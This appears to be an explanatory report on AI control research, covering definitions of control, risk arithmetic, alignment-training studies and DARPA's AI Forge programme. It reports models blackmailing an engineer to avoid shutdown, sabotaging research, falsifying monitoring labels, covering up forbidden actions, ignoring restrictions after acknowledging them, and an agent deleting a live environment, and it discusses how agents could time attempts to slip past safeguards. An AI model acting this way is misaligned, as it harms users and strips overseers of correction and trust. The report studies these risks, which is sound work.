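# AI control as a research agenda: keeping capable systems under human direction, and what would count as a breakthrough

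## What does it mean to keep an AI system under human direction?

AI control research aims to keep capable AI systems within limits, open to correction and answerable to people. It covers both systems that behave as their makers planned and systems that came out of training with goals nobody intended. Computer scientists, engineers, security specialists and defence agencies all work on it, but they do not all mean the same thing by "control".

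### Models, training and agents

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. Frontier models, such as those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers train these models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. An automated procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a very large body of examples, and later rounds of training favour the kinds of answer the developers prefer. Developers therefore shape the model's goals only indirectly, and they cannot simply read those goals off the numbers. Deployment begins when people, either the public or the company's own staff, start using the trained model.

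An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, using software tools or machines, instead of only answering questions. Its model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back to the model as input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. Frontier companies now acknowledge running tens of thousands of agents internally at any given time to speed up their own research, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

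Suppose an AI agent works in an intelligence office that receives several hundred reports a day. The agent sorts them by subject and urgency, checks names and places against databases, and drafts requests for collection, which means gathering new information, for example by pointing a satellite at a harbour. An analyst reads the reports the agent ranks highest and signs or rejects each request. The analyst's unit is the operator, meaning the people responsible for the system while it is in use. The work is mostly clerical, but a misfiled report can cause the office to miss a warning, and a careless request can waste a satellite pass or reveal to outsiders what the office wants to know.

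### Four uses of the word "control"

Engineers use "control" to refer to feedback. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things), described control in 1948 as the use of communication and feedback to steer a system towards a goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) also quotes a 1990 textbook by John Doyle and co-authors, in which the aim is to "make some output, say y, behave in a desired way" by manipulating an input u. A thermostat, for example, adjusts a heater to keep a room at a set temperature. In the analyst's office, y might be the number of urgent reports still unread at noon, and u the share of all reports that the agent passes up. The unit counts the backlog, compares it with a target and adjusts the share. This loop can hold the backlog steady for months while the agent misjudges which reports are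 urgent, because it corrects only what somebody measures.

*Controllable AI* (2026) applies the engineer's view to generative models, which produce text and images. In the paper, the controller sees only a readout, not the model's internal state, and acts only through interventions. The analyst is in much the same position. She sees rankings and drafts, and she can intervene by giving new instructions, changing permissions or using the off switch.

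The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, uses the term much more broadly. *AI Forge*, its June 2026 guide to a programme of university research, defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent". This includes specifying goals, preventing unintended behaviour, correcting errors quickly and extending human oversight as systems grow more capable. By this standard, the office has control if the agent consistently does what the analyst means, and a steady backlog is very little evidence of that.

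What the analyst means can be hard to pin down. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, set out four types of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020. Suppose the analyst types "send me everything on the port":

- Under explicit control, the agent follows the words and delivers forty thousand files.
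- Under implicit control, it applies common sense and sends the recent ones.
- Under intention-based control, it works out that she is worried about a particular shipment and adds customs records that she did not mention.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for a command at all, and files a collection request because it expects her to approve.

Yampolskiy argued that purely literal obedience is unsafe and that full delegation amounts to losing control. Between these extremes, giving the agent more freedom to interpret a request leads to fewer absurd results but makes the agent harder to predict.

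In the narrow sense, "control" means measures meant to prevent unacceptable harm even if an AI system is misaligned and works against them. Alignment means making a system try to do what its designers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues other goals. Uuk and colleagues write that "an unaligned system might still be controlled through sufficient safety measures". The office might let the agent read its databases but not alter them, hold every request until the analyst signs it, and keep a log that the agent cannot edit. An agent that sorted badly on purpose would then fail DARPA's definition outright, but it could not send a satellite anywhere without the analyst's signature. It could still bury an important report, which the signature rule would not prevent, so whether the office has narrow control depends on which harms it considers unacceptable. DARPA's broad programme includes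 this narrow idea, since its work on containment begins by "assuming that the agent it contains may not be inherently trustworthy".

*Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) defines controllability, which is a property of the system itself, as "the ability of a deployed AI system to yield to explicit runtime authority". Runtime is the period when a deployed system is working, rather than being trained or tested. People must be able to halt, override, redirect or constrain the system. It must also stay useful when nobody is giving such commands, which rules out an agent that is safe only because it does nothing.

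Suppose the head of the analyst's unit learns at 10:40 that one database holds files the office has no right to search, and orders the agent to stop using it. A controllable agent stops using it mid-task and still observes the ban at the end of the day. Li and colleagues call this continued compliance persistence, and in their tests agents often acknowledged a restriction and then carried on with parts of the forbidden task. An agent that had understood the analyst's wishes perfectly until then could still fail to comply. Another agent might rank the wrong reports for a week but stop as soon as it was told to, which would give the office controllability without control in the broad sense.

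ISO's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, addresses the same property. It covers whether people can observe the system's state, how the system reacts to uncertainty, how control passes from one party to another, and what time and other resources that transfer takes. These demands are easy to overlook. An analyst who takes over a half-finished task, for example, has to find out what the agent has already done before she can decide sensibly what to do next.

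### What an office needs in order to be in control

The four uses above mostly concern what people can do to a machine. Chin and colleagues focus instead on whether people can achieve what they want, and define control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those ...". This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that come from luck, such as winning the lottery. They call whoever sets the goals an entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach them a system. The analyst's unit is an entity, and its system consists of the agent, the databases and the unit's own staff. The two can overlap, because an agent that breaks a job into steps sets small goals of its own. Chin and colleagues are willing to treat such an agent as an entity too, without supposing that it is conscious.

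From this definition they derive four requirements.

**Setting and resetting goals.** The unit has to be able to decide what it wants to know and to change its mind. Suppose a crisis moves from a land border to a port, but the agent's sorting rules date from the spring and the contractor needs six weeks to rewrite them. Until then, the unit will keep receiving excellent material about the border rather than the port. The unit can also lose control of its goals more slowly, if analysts drift towards the questions the agent answers well and stop asking the others. Agents can also reset goals that should be left to their owners. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment of a cloud service, AWS Cost Explorer, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Chin and colleagues interpret this as a case where the agent inadvertently had the authority to reset some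 of its owner's goals.

**A working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening** extends the engineer's control loop to include people and institutions. Sensing fails in the office if the analyst sees only the reports that the agent ranks highest, because she then misses the agent's worst mistakes. It can also fail when the raw data is good but the system misreads it. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but its software failed to classify her accurately or predict her path. The paper connects such failures to a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which holds that a good regulator needs a good model of what it regulates.

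Decisions can also reinforce themselves. If the agent ranks the port highly, it drafts more requests about the port, the new collection produces more reports on it, and those reports raise its ranking further. Intervention fails when it comes too late or in the wrong place, as when the analyst corrects a draft that has already been sent.

Keeping an AI system under human direction requires enough capacity to respond to disturbances. Ashby's law of requisite variety, from 1956, holds that a regulator needs a range of responses at least as wide as the range of disturbances it must counter. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do in practice. The agent may be able to search eight databases but be instructed to use only two, and only those two count in a crisis. The people in the system have limits too. If the number of reports rises tenfold overnight, the agent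 may keep pace while the one analyst who signs its requests does not, and she must either hold everything up or sign without reading.

Adding AI does not always add capacity, because organisations may cut staff and the people who remain may lose skill. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that an AI assistant handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats. It shrank its workforce, then later admitted that it had gone too far and resumed hiring. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which participants worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant. If analysts respond the same way, an office that switches off a misbehaving agent will have staff who are worse at the sorting than they were before the agent arrived. Nobody has shown that these results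 carry over to intelligence work, but the risk is a reason to doubt that "we can always turn it off" is much of an assurance.

Subsystems need goals that are aligned with those of the whole system, here meaning that acting on one goal helps to achieve the other. The goals need not be the same. Problems often arise when a system is scored on a stand-in for the real goal. If the unit scores the agent by the share of its requests that the analyst signs, the agent does best by drafting safe, routine requests and leaving out the unusual one that matters. Goals can also clash between systems of equal rank. Two booksellers on Amazon once used repricing programs that reacted to each other until a single book was priced at more than $23 million. A similar spiral could occur if two offices' agents competed for the same satellite, each raising the stated urgency of its requests to beat the other.

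Perhaps the paper's most practical point is that these requirements conflict, because rules that keep a subsystem in line usually reduce what it can do. If the analyst must approve every database query, the agent will rarely stray, but it will be of little use when the number of reports surges. If she approves nothing, it can handle the surge but may make mistakes just as quickly. The paper gives no formula for the right balance and leaves the higher-level loop to keep readjusting it. In the office, this means someone has to keep checking whether the rules still suit the week's work.

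The categories also overlap, as the authors accept. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. An investigator could call that a lack of capacity, because the seal did not work at that temperature, or a misaligned goal, because the pressure to launch often conflicted with safety. The framework is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a failure than as a measure of how much control an office has.

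### Degrees of control, and its loss

On this account, nobody has absolute control, because every goal is uncertain, every loop has faults, no system can counter every disturbance, and anyone who relies on other people or on autonomous machines has handed over some of the power to act. Control is therefore a matter of degree, and a statement about it means little unless it specifies who has control and at what level. If the agent misfiles a batch of reports, the unit has lost control of sorting, but it keeps control of the goal that the sorting was for if a colleague notices and the unit still answers its government's question in time. The unit can also lose control of the goal while every part works as designed, if it answers a question that no longer matters.

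By the same definition, people can lose control without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Neither Kiro nor Klarna's assistant was more intelligent than the people around it. If being in control means reaching one's goals, a machine can make people lose control just by getting in the way, without gaining control itself. Courts that receive large amounts of AI-generated evidence, which takes far less effort to make than to check, can become unable to do their work even though no AI system is trying to run them.

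This definition is so wide that, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge, a person who misses a train has lost control. That is reasonable for diagnosing failures, but too loose for a regulator who has to decide when to step in. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec, whom they discuss, object that outsiders can only ever disturb a complex social system and that controlling one is a "fantasy". Chin and colleagues reply that the alternative these critics recommend, observing a system and shaping its conditions, is very close to what they themselves call control. The reply seems right, though it succeeds partly because Chin and colleagues define control less strictly than their critics do.

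Other writers keep "loss of control" for much graver events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, "with regaining control being either extremely costly or impossible". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) traces this view to earlier safety writing, which treated loss of control as a single threshold, and argues for a scale that varies in severity and over time. One such scale, by Stix and colleagues, has three degrees:

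| Degree | Severity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Low | Low |
| Bounded loss of control | High | Low |
| Strict loss of control | High | High |

Persistence here means how hard the consequences are to interrupt. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* uses the same three degrees and dates the first series of real-world bounded incidents to 2026, all of which began with systems companies were using internally.

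What the evidence appears to show depends on how loss of control is defined. On the wide definition, loss of control through AI has already happened many times. Uuk and colleagues considered only systems that seek power and resist correction. They assessed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and judged the evidence for this danger "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality of the studies, not the probability of the event. Both findings can be true if loss of control is defined as a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, or secure the outcomes they rely on.

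Research planners define control differently again. Scientists, developers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They divided the field, mainly by stage, into risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience, the last of which they had not treated as a separate area the year before. Control here means monitoring a system once it exists and intervening where needed, often through a feedback loop, which is close to the engineer's use of the word. It also includes control in the narrow sense, which is work on highly capable systems that might undermine their own oversight.

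Most of what DARPA calls control falls under other categories in the Singapore scheme. Testing an agent before a mission counts as risk assessment, and building a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what an agent can reach and change, counts as development. Only intervention at runtime is clearly control in both. Training the analyst's agent to stop and ask when it is unsure is control by DARPA's definition but development by Singapore's.

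## Why is control studied separately from alignment?

Control in the narrow sense, meaning safeguards that hold even if an AI system works against them, is a young field. Researchers at the non-profit Redwood Research coined the term "AI control" in December 2023, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published no research papers on control between January 2022 and July 2024, although all three were already working on alignment. The case for studying control separately from alignment rests on an argument about probability.

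### Attempt and success

Alignment researchers ask whether an AI system will attempt something harmful, while control researchers ask whether an attempt would succeed. Suppose training left the agent in the intelligence office determined to score well and willing to alter the analyst's records to hide its mistakes. Alignment researchers aim to stop that disposition from forming. Control researchers assume it has formed and ask whether the agent can get access to the records. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) similarly distinguishes controlling an AI system's motivations from controlling the options available to it.

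The two questions fit into one equation:

**P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt)**

The risk that a system deliberately causes harm is the probability that it tries, multiplied by the probability that an attempt would succeed. This excludes harm from accidental misfiling or from a person's harmful order. If the agent has a 10% chance of trying to alter the records this year, and an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, the risk is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

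Now suppose the office took the second figure from tests that were too easy, and a real attempt would work half the time. The risk is then 10% × 50%, or 5%, which is five times what the office thought, even though it judged the agent's motives correctly.

Proponents of control still prefer to rely on the second figure because, they say, capabilities are easier to test than motives. The office can hire skilled people, tell them to alter the records by any means they can find, and count how often they succeed. If the best of them fail, a less skilled agent should fail too. Motives can't be tested this way, because an agent that means well and one that is waiting for a better moment will both leave the records alone while the testers watch. CSET compares testing an agent to running a background check on an employee, which is worth doing but does not replace other precautions.

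An office that knows nothing about the agent's motives can assume the worst and set P(attempt) to 100%. The risk then equals the chance that an attempt succeeds, which in the example is 10% according to the office's tests and 50% in reality. Few organisations would accept either figure for a serious harm. To justify relying on control alone, the office therefore needs a chance of success far below 10%, and tests that can show it is that low.

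Tests of control measures have to allow for an agent that chooses when to act. Suppose an agent gets ten chances a year to alter records, and safeguards would stop it on all but one. It would succeed 10% of the time if it picked a chance at random, but every time if it could recognise the unguarded chance and wait for it. An average over ordinary cases would hide this difference, which is one reason control researchers work from the worst case.

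Small risks also add up over many tasks. Suppose the agent attempts harm in one task out of every 10,000, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Over 100,000 tasks the office should expect about ten attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the staff notice the first attempt and withdraw the agent before it tries again, the chance of harm falls to about 10%. A log that exposes failed attempts can therefore greatly reduce the risk, even if it blocks nothing.

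### How far does alignment training carry over?

If developers could reliably train the chance of an attempt down to zero, they would not need to work on the second factor. But training covers a limited set of examples, and an agent in use will meet situations unlike any of them. Researchers use the term "generalisation" for how trained behaviour carries over to new situations.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a failure the company had reported the year before. In fictional ethical dilemmas, models from several developers had sometimes chosen serious wrongdoing, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The team trained Anthropic's models in different ways and measured how often each version still chose the harmful option.

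They attribute the failure to a gap in the earlier safety training, which for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. When a model had to act as an agent, it seems to have reverted to patterns learned in pretraining, which included a good deal of science fiction about dangerous machines. In one of the test stories, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI character had a name other than Claude.

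The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, in all of which the AI declined the harmful option. They then tried examples in which the AI also reasoned openly about its values. Finally, they tried quite different examples, in which a person faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The results below are averages over three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.

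| Examples used in training | Amount of text | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI declines in near-copies of the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| AI advises a person in a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text, but their quality mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. When the team skipped this step, the rate of harmful choices rose back to 19%.

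Training on near-copies of the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, and the audit result matters more for the case for control. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released, had this kind of training and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those examples. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it. It lowers the estimate of P(attempt) in the equation much more than it lowers P(attempt) itself.

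Other training did carry over. The model trained on the advice examples also did best in the audits. The team also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail, and the benefit of such documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. Ordinary safety training also worked slightly better on the dilemmas when the team added descriptions of tools that the model had no reason to use.

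So alignment training can generalise, and developers are learning which kinds do. But a rate of 19% is far from zero, and even a rate of zero would apply only to the scenarios tested. Kutasov and colleagues accept that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. They also cannot fully explain why some of their methods work, so it is hard to predict whether those methods will keep working in more capable models.

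A good score can also mean that a model recognised the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses Anthropic's study of this evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model. In that study, simple activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals directly, worked better than more complex methods. Kutasov and colleagues avoided one version of the problem by using models whose general training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Those models could not have learned of it from published accounts, but they might still have noticed that the story was contrived.

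In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about the values they were meant to have before the usual alignment training began. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on what they had read beforehand. Someone who inspected only the alignment training therefore could not tell which values a model had learned.

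The most encouraging results concern faults that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten such faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents could improve their methods because they had a benchmark to measure their progress, but no such benchmark exists for a motive that a model conceals.

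Researchers have also found that models trained to write insecure computer code sometimes begin to deceive people or give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Training on a narrow task can therefore improve or worsen a model's behaviour beyond that task, and developers cannot yet predict which effect a given set of examples will have.

*Returning to ARC*, an essay on the prospects for alignment research, explains why training could fail in principle to align a capable system. Suppose that the system develops ambitious long-term goals of its own during training. It may then behave well to earn reward and hide those goals. Because the reward depends only on behaviour, training would reinforce the system and might make it more capable without correcting its goals. *Returning to ARC* concludes that developers have "only very crude tools to control how models generalize". The argument does not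 show how often training fails in this way.

Misbehaviour has also appeared outside fictional dilemmas. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. His team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of models, now spends much of its time investigating why these incidents happened and how training shapes a model's later behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic also published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI systems. Such incidents show that P(attempt) is above zero for current systems, but estimating how far above would also require a count of all the tasks that went well.

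Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and much of it concerns Anthropic's own models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies may get different results with the same methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. That combination is quite common among supporters of control research, who can believe that today's agents rarely attempt harm and still want safeguards in place before they have to rely on that belief.

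### A disputed boundary

The equation has two factors, but research does not divide neatly between them. Cutting an agent off from the internet is clearly control, since it changes what the agent can do without changing its goals. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can reward honest answers, is clearly alignment. Some researchers point out that most other techniques serve both aims, including interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), AI systems that criticise other AI systems' work, the detection of unusual behaviour, and capability tests.

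Some advocates of control have suggested that a company with two safety teams that expects dangerously powerful AI soon should put the stronger team on control. The critics object that if most research helps with both control and alignment, little of the work would belong to only one team. They accept that the distinction makes sense when a company decides which safeguards to use.

Defenders reply that the distinction is meant to sort reasons for confidence, not research projects. A company might believe its agent is safe because the agent would not do harm, or because it could not do harm without someone catching it. One technique can support either belief. Suppose a detector picks up signs of concealment in the agent's internal signals. Developers can use it during training to find which examples taught the agent to conceal things, which supports the first belief. The office can use the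 same detector at runtime to hold back suspicious drafts, which supports the second.

The reply is convincing. If the developers train the agent until the detector stops flagging it, the agent may just learn to conceal things in ways the detector misses, much as training on near-copies of a test can spoil the test. The office would then count one piece of evidence twice, multiplying two small numbers to get a very small risk when both numbers depended on a detector that no longer worked. Someone who claims both kinds of confidence needs to show that they do not fail together.

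*Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"*, a forum post that appeared before Redwood coined its term, draws the line by mechanism instead. Alignment covers whatever directly affects how an agent chooses its actions, such as its rewards and training examples. Control covers the measures that leave those choices alone, such as monitoring, limits on capability and an off switch. The post sets the two against each other in a grid, which for the office would look like this:

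| | Agent shares the office's goals | Agent has other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in place | The agent is useful, and staff can usually recover from its mistakes | The safeguards contain the agent, and the office should probably switch it off |
| No safeguards | The agent is useful, but a rare mistake could be very costly | Nothing stands between the agent and the harm |

An agent with good goals and no safeguards can still make mistakes that nobody can reverse, so control has some value even if alignment succeeds.

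DARPA's five control challenges do not follow either distinction between control and alignment. The first deals with training objectives that fail to capture what people want, and with abilities that work in training but fail in a new situation. Those are standard alignment problems, and the guide proposes to solve them inside the model. The third challenge, on containment, instead assumes an untrustworthy agent. The fourth concerns intervention at runtime, but one of its suggested methods is activation steering, which would count as alignment by the forum post's definition because it directly affects how the agent chooses its actions.

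The programme's second cycle still mixes control with alignment. GovSignals, which hosts a website for AI Forge, lists three control challenges for it. One is to enforce authorised limits, which bears on whether an agent's attempt to exceed them would succeed. Another is to verify that agents stay steerable as objectives change, which has at least as much to do with the agent's dispositions. The last concerns AI systems that carry out research and experiments by themselves, where both matter.

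The Singapore planners separate control from alignment more cleanly, as *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) had done a year before the 2026 meeting. DARPA's wider definition suits a customer who wants a system that works and does not mind which field supplies the method. However, it allows a research team to report progress on AI control after making an agent less likely to attempt harm, less likely to succeed at it, or neither. An official reading the report has to find out which factor the team measured.

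### Can control last as systems improve?

A common objection is that control without alignment becomes unstable as AI systems grow more capable. The equation shows why. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 10% and good safeguards hold the chance of success to 1%, for a risk of 0.1%. If a more skilled agent later succeeds half the time against the same safeguards, the risk rises to 5%. To bring it back to 0.1% by alignment alone, developers would have to cut the chance of an attempt from 10% to 0.2%. A company that had relied on its safeguards and neglected alignment would have to make that improvement quickly.

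*Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"* takes the objection further, arguing that control tools would probably be useless against systems that far surpass people, and that the best remaining outcome might be a world of aligned AI systems that nobody really controls. CSET, by contrast, considers it unclear whether future progress will favour the safeguards or the agents trying to evade them. One of its concerns is that many safeguards rely on older, weaker models to oversee newer, stronger ones, because people can more easily establish that a weaker model is trustworthy. That arrangement gets harder to maintain as the gap in ability widens.

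Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers, but there are already signs that this method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. He also says OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings mean that a monitor who reads only the written reasoning will see less of what matters, though neither shows that a model is hiding anything. Lindsey's team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal signals instead, so this weakness may be temporary.

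Supporters of control reply that they never proposed it as a replacement for alignment. CSET, whose account was co-written by a Redwood employee, calls alignment the first line of defence and control the second. On this view, safeguards that hold give people time to put capable systems to work, including on alignment research. When someone notices a failed attempt to get around the safeguards, it also reveals a fault that training left behind. The forum post is pessimistic about the long run, but it also recommends investing in control tools early, for much the same reason.

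The objection that control is unstable also applies to alignment. *Returning to ARC* describes a significant risk that current alignment research may not scale to superhuman AI. If that is right, a company that dropped control to concentrate on alignment would be relying on methods that might fail at about the same time as the safeguards it gave up. While both approaches are uncertain, it makes sense to work on both, unless work on one takes far too many resources from the other. CSET notes that safeguards can slow an agent down and use computing power and skilled staff time, both of which are scarce in a competitive industry.

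It is still disputed whether alignment can catch up in the time that control provides, and whether anyone would notice that time running out. CSET doubts that current tests would give a clear warning, because they depend on attackers of roughly human skill. An agent more skilled than the testers could get through safeguards that had passed every test. The office would then again believe the figure was 10% when it was really 50%.

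## Why do defence agencies fund their own control research?

Defence and intelligence agencies want to use AI agents in work where a mistake can cost lives, but they cannot yet predict well enough how those agents will behave. In 2025 the US government decided to fund its own research on the problem. The officials who run the programme argue that the companies building frontier models have too little commercial reason to do this work.

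### From the Action Plan to AI Forge

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, is largely about speeding up American AI and removing regulation, but it also gives a defence reason for control research. According to the plan (archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), engineers know in outline how language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the models' behaviour hard to predict, so they are hard to use in defence. Breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness could let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains".

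The White House wanted control research because it wanted to use more AI. An intelligence office that cannot trust an agent with its secret files will not give the agent access to them, however capable the agent is.

The plan recommended that DARPA lead a research programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. It also recommended that the government give the same subjects priority in its next national research plan, and that agencies organise a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses, including in "use control". The plan did not define control. The very broad definition that AI Forge uses came later, from DARPA's guide.

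AI Forge grew out of the first recommendation. In January 2026 its organisers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA reports that the participants agreed on the most important problems, but its guide doesn't name the companies or record any disagreements. The guide, published on 1 June, lists 15 challenges, five in each of three research areas. DARPA plans to revise it every six months, so the first revision was due in December 2026.

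### What separates the three research areas

Suppose the agent in the intelligence office puts an urgent report about a port at the bottom of the pile. Interpretability researchers would try to trace the ranking to something inside the model or to an earlier step in the agent's work. Control researchers would try to prevent or correct the mistake if the fault lies in the agent itself, such as in its training or a recent update. Adversarial robustness researchers would deal with an enemy who had caused the mistake on purpose, perhaps by planting false material in the training data.

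The boundaries are loose in practice, and a team could reasonably enter the same project under two headings. A sandbox limits the damage whether the agent went wrong by itself or an enemy misled it. DARPA's work on correcting agents at runtime also relies on interpretability tools to diagnose what went wrong.

The five control challenges ask researchers to develop:

1. models that recognise when they are unsure and ask a person for direction
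2. verifiable records of where a system's data, code and model came from and how they changed
3. sandboxes that come with strong evidence that their limits hold
4. fast, automatic ways to correct an agent that goes astray while it is working
5. tests that predict how an agent will perform on a real mission.

### How a university team gets the money

DARPA first gauged interest through *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information that gave universities three weeks to describe their staff, facilities and experience in at most eight pages. DARPA received nearly 130 responses and took them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". Each university could respond only once, so the figure counts institutions rather than research teams. The responses show that many universities would like this money, but they are weaker evidence of how many have a promising idea, since responding involved no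 commitment.

GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes how the competition works. Riverside Research, the non-profit that administers the awards, sends out the call. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on a single challenge, so a university with strong groups in both sandboxing and testing has to choose between them. A governing council picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then selects the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university for its project, called a Project Venture. The university's team has 12 months to do the work and then demonstrates its results to the council.

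In the conference slides *Frontier AI for National Security*, the programme's manager, Marge (2026), says that DARPA leads the council with NSF as co-lead. The slides also show two advisory boards, one drawn from frontier AI companies and the other representing national security agencies. The companies therefore help guide research on their own products. DARPA also warned universities that company representatives who joined the forum might read the universities' responses.

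Only US universities and military academies can take part, which excludes national laboratories. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and must spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project. Other foreign researchers can join with approval.

In June DARPA described making several awards a year, ranging from $750,000 to $3 million or more. It capped awards in the first cycle at $1.5 million each, including labour and overheads. Ten awards at that cap would cost $15 million a year. The cap excludes computing, which can be a large expense in work on frontier models. Teams estimate their cloud computing or model access needs separately, with no fixed limit per project, so an award may be worth much more than its cash value.

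DARPA expects teams to share what they make, preferably under a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. AI companies can then build the results into their products without negotiating with a university. Foreign militaries can use them too. That drawback is probably acceptable for a method of testing agents or recording their updates, because outside experts can also look for flaws in the method before an American agency depends on it.

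The short terms are deliberate. Marge contrasts them with rigid government procurement that takes years, and GovSignals expects a new call about every six months. A year is long enough to build a tool and show that it works on current models, but a team would probably need to win funding again to find out whether the tool still works on the models that replace them.

In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results, and its AI Forge home page showed the first cycle as closed. DARPA's programme page still listed no winners on 24 October, and no award, result or revised guide had been publicly announced by 5 December. Some teams may have started work without an announcement, but AI Forge has not yet produced public evidence about whether its approach works.

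### Does industry neglect these problems?

DARPA argues that the challenges need public money because they "lack immediate commercial payoff", which leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". Marge puts it more strongly in his slides: "The market will not solve this organically." He says companies have enormous computing power but a narrow commercial focus, while universities study a wide range of problems but lack the computing power for frontier work. AI Forge is meant to combine the two.

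The claim about companies was easier to defend a few years ago. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a 2024 review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Williams found no control papers from the three leading developers between January 2022 and July 2024. *ControlConf 2026* (2026) describes how quickly the field has changed since then. In it, the research organisation FAR.AI reports on a conference it hosted with Redwood Research in April 2026, which drew 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. A year earlier, control had been "mostly a research conversation", with dedicated teams at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. By the time of the conference, companies were using control measures in their daily work.

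OpenAI, for example, reported that it used frontier models to monitor its internal coding agents. It was detecting some misbehaviour but had not observed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. Anthropic had given its coding agent, Claude Code, a mode in which a model decides whether to permit each action, so that the user does not have to approve every command. Anthropic and Meta had begun to publish tests of whether their models could carry out sabotage unnoticed. An evaluator from METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security to find weaknesses.

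FAR.AI has an interest in showing that the field is growing, and none of these examples proves that the measures work well. But they are evidence that control can have a commercial payoff. A company whose own agents write its software has a direct reason to monitor them. Claude Code's permission mode also saves customers time, so it is a selling point as well as a safeguard.

The table compares the work reported in *ControlConf 2026* and the alignment training described earlier with DARPA's five challenges. The last column lists what DARPA asks for in its guide beyond what an ordinary business would want.

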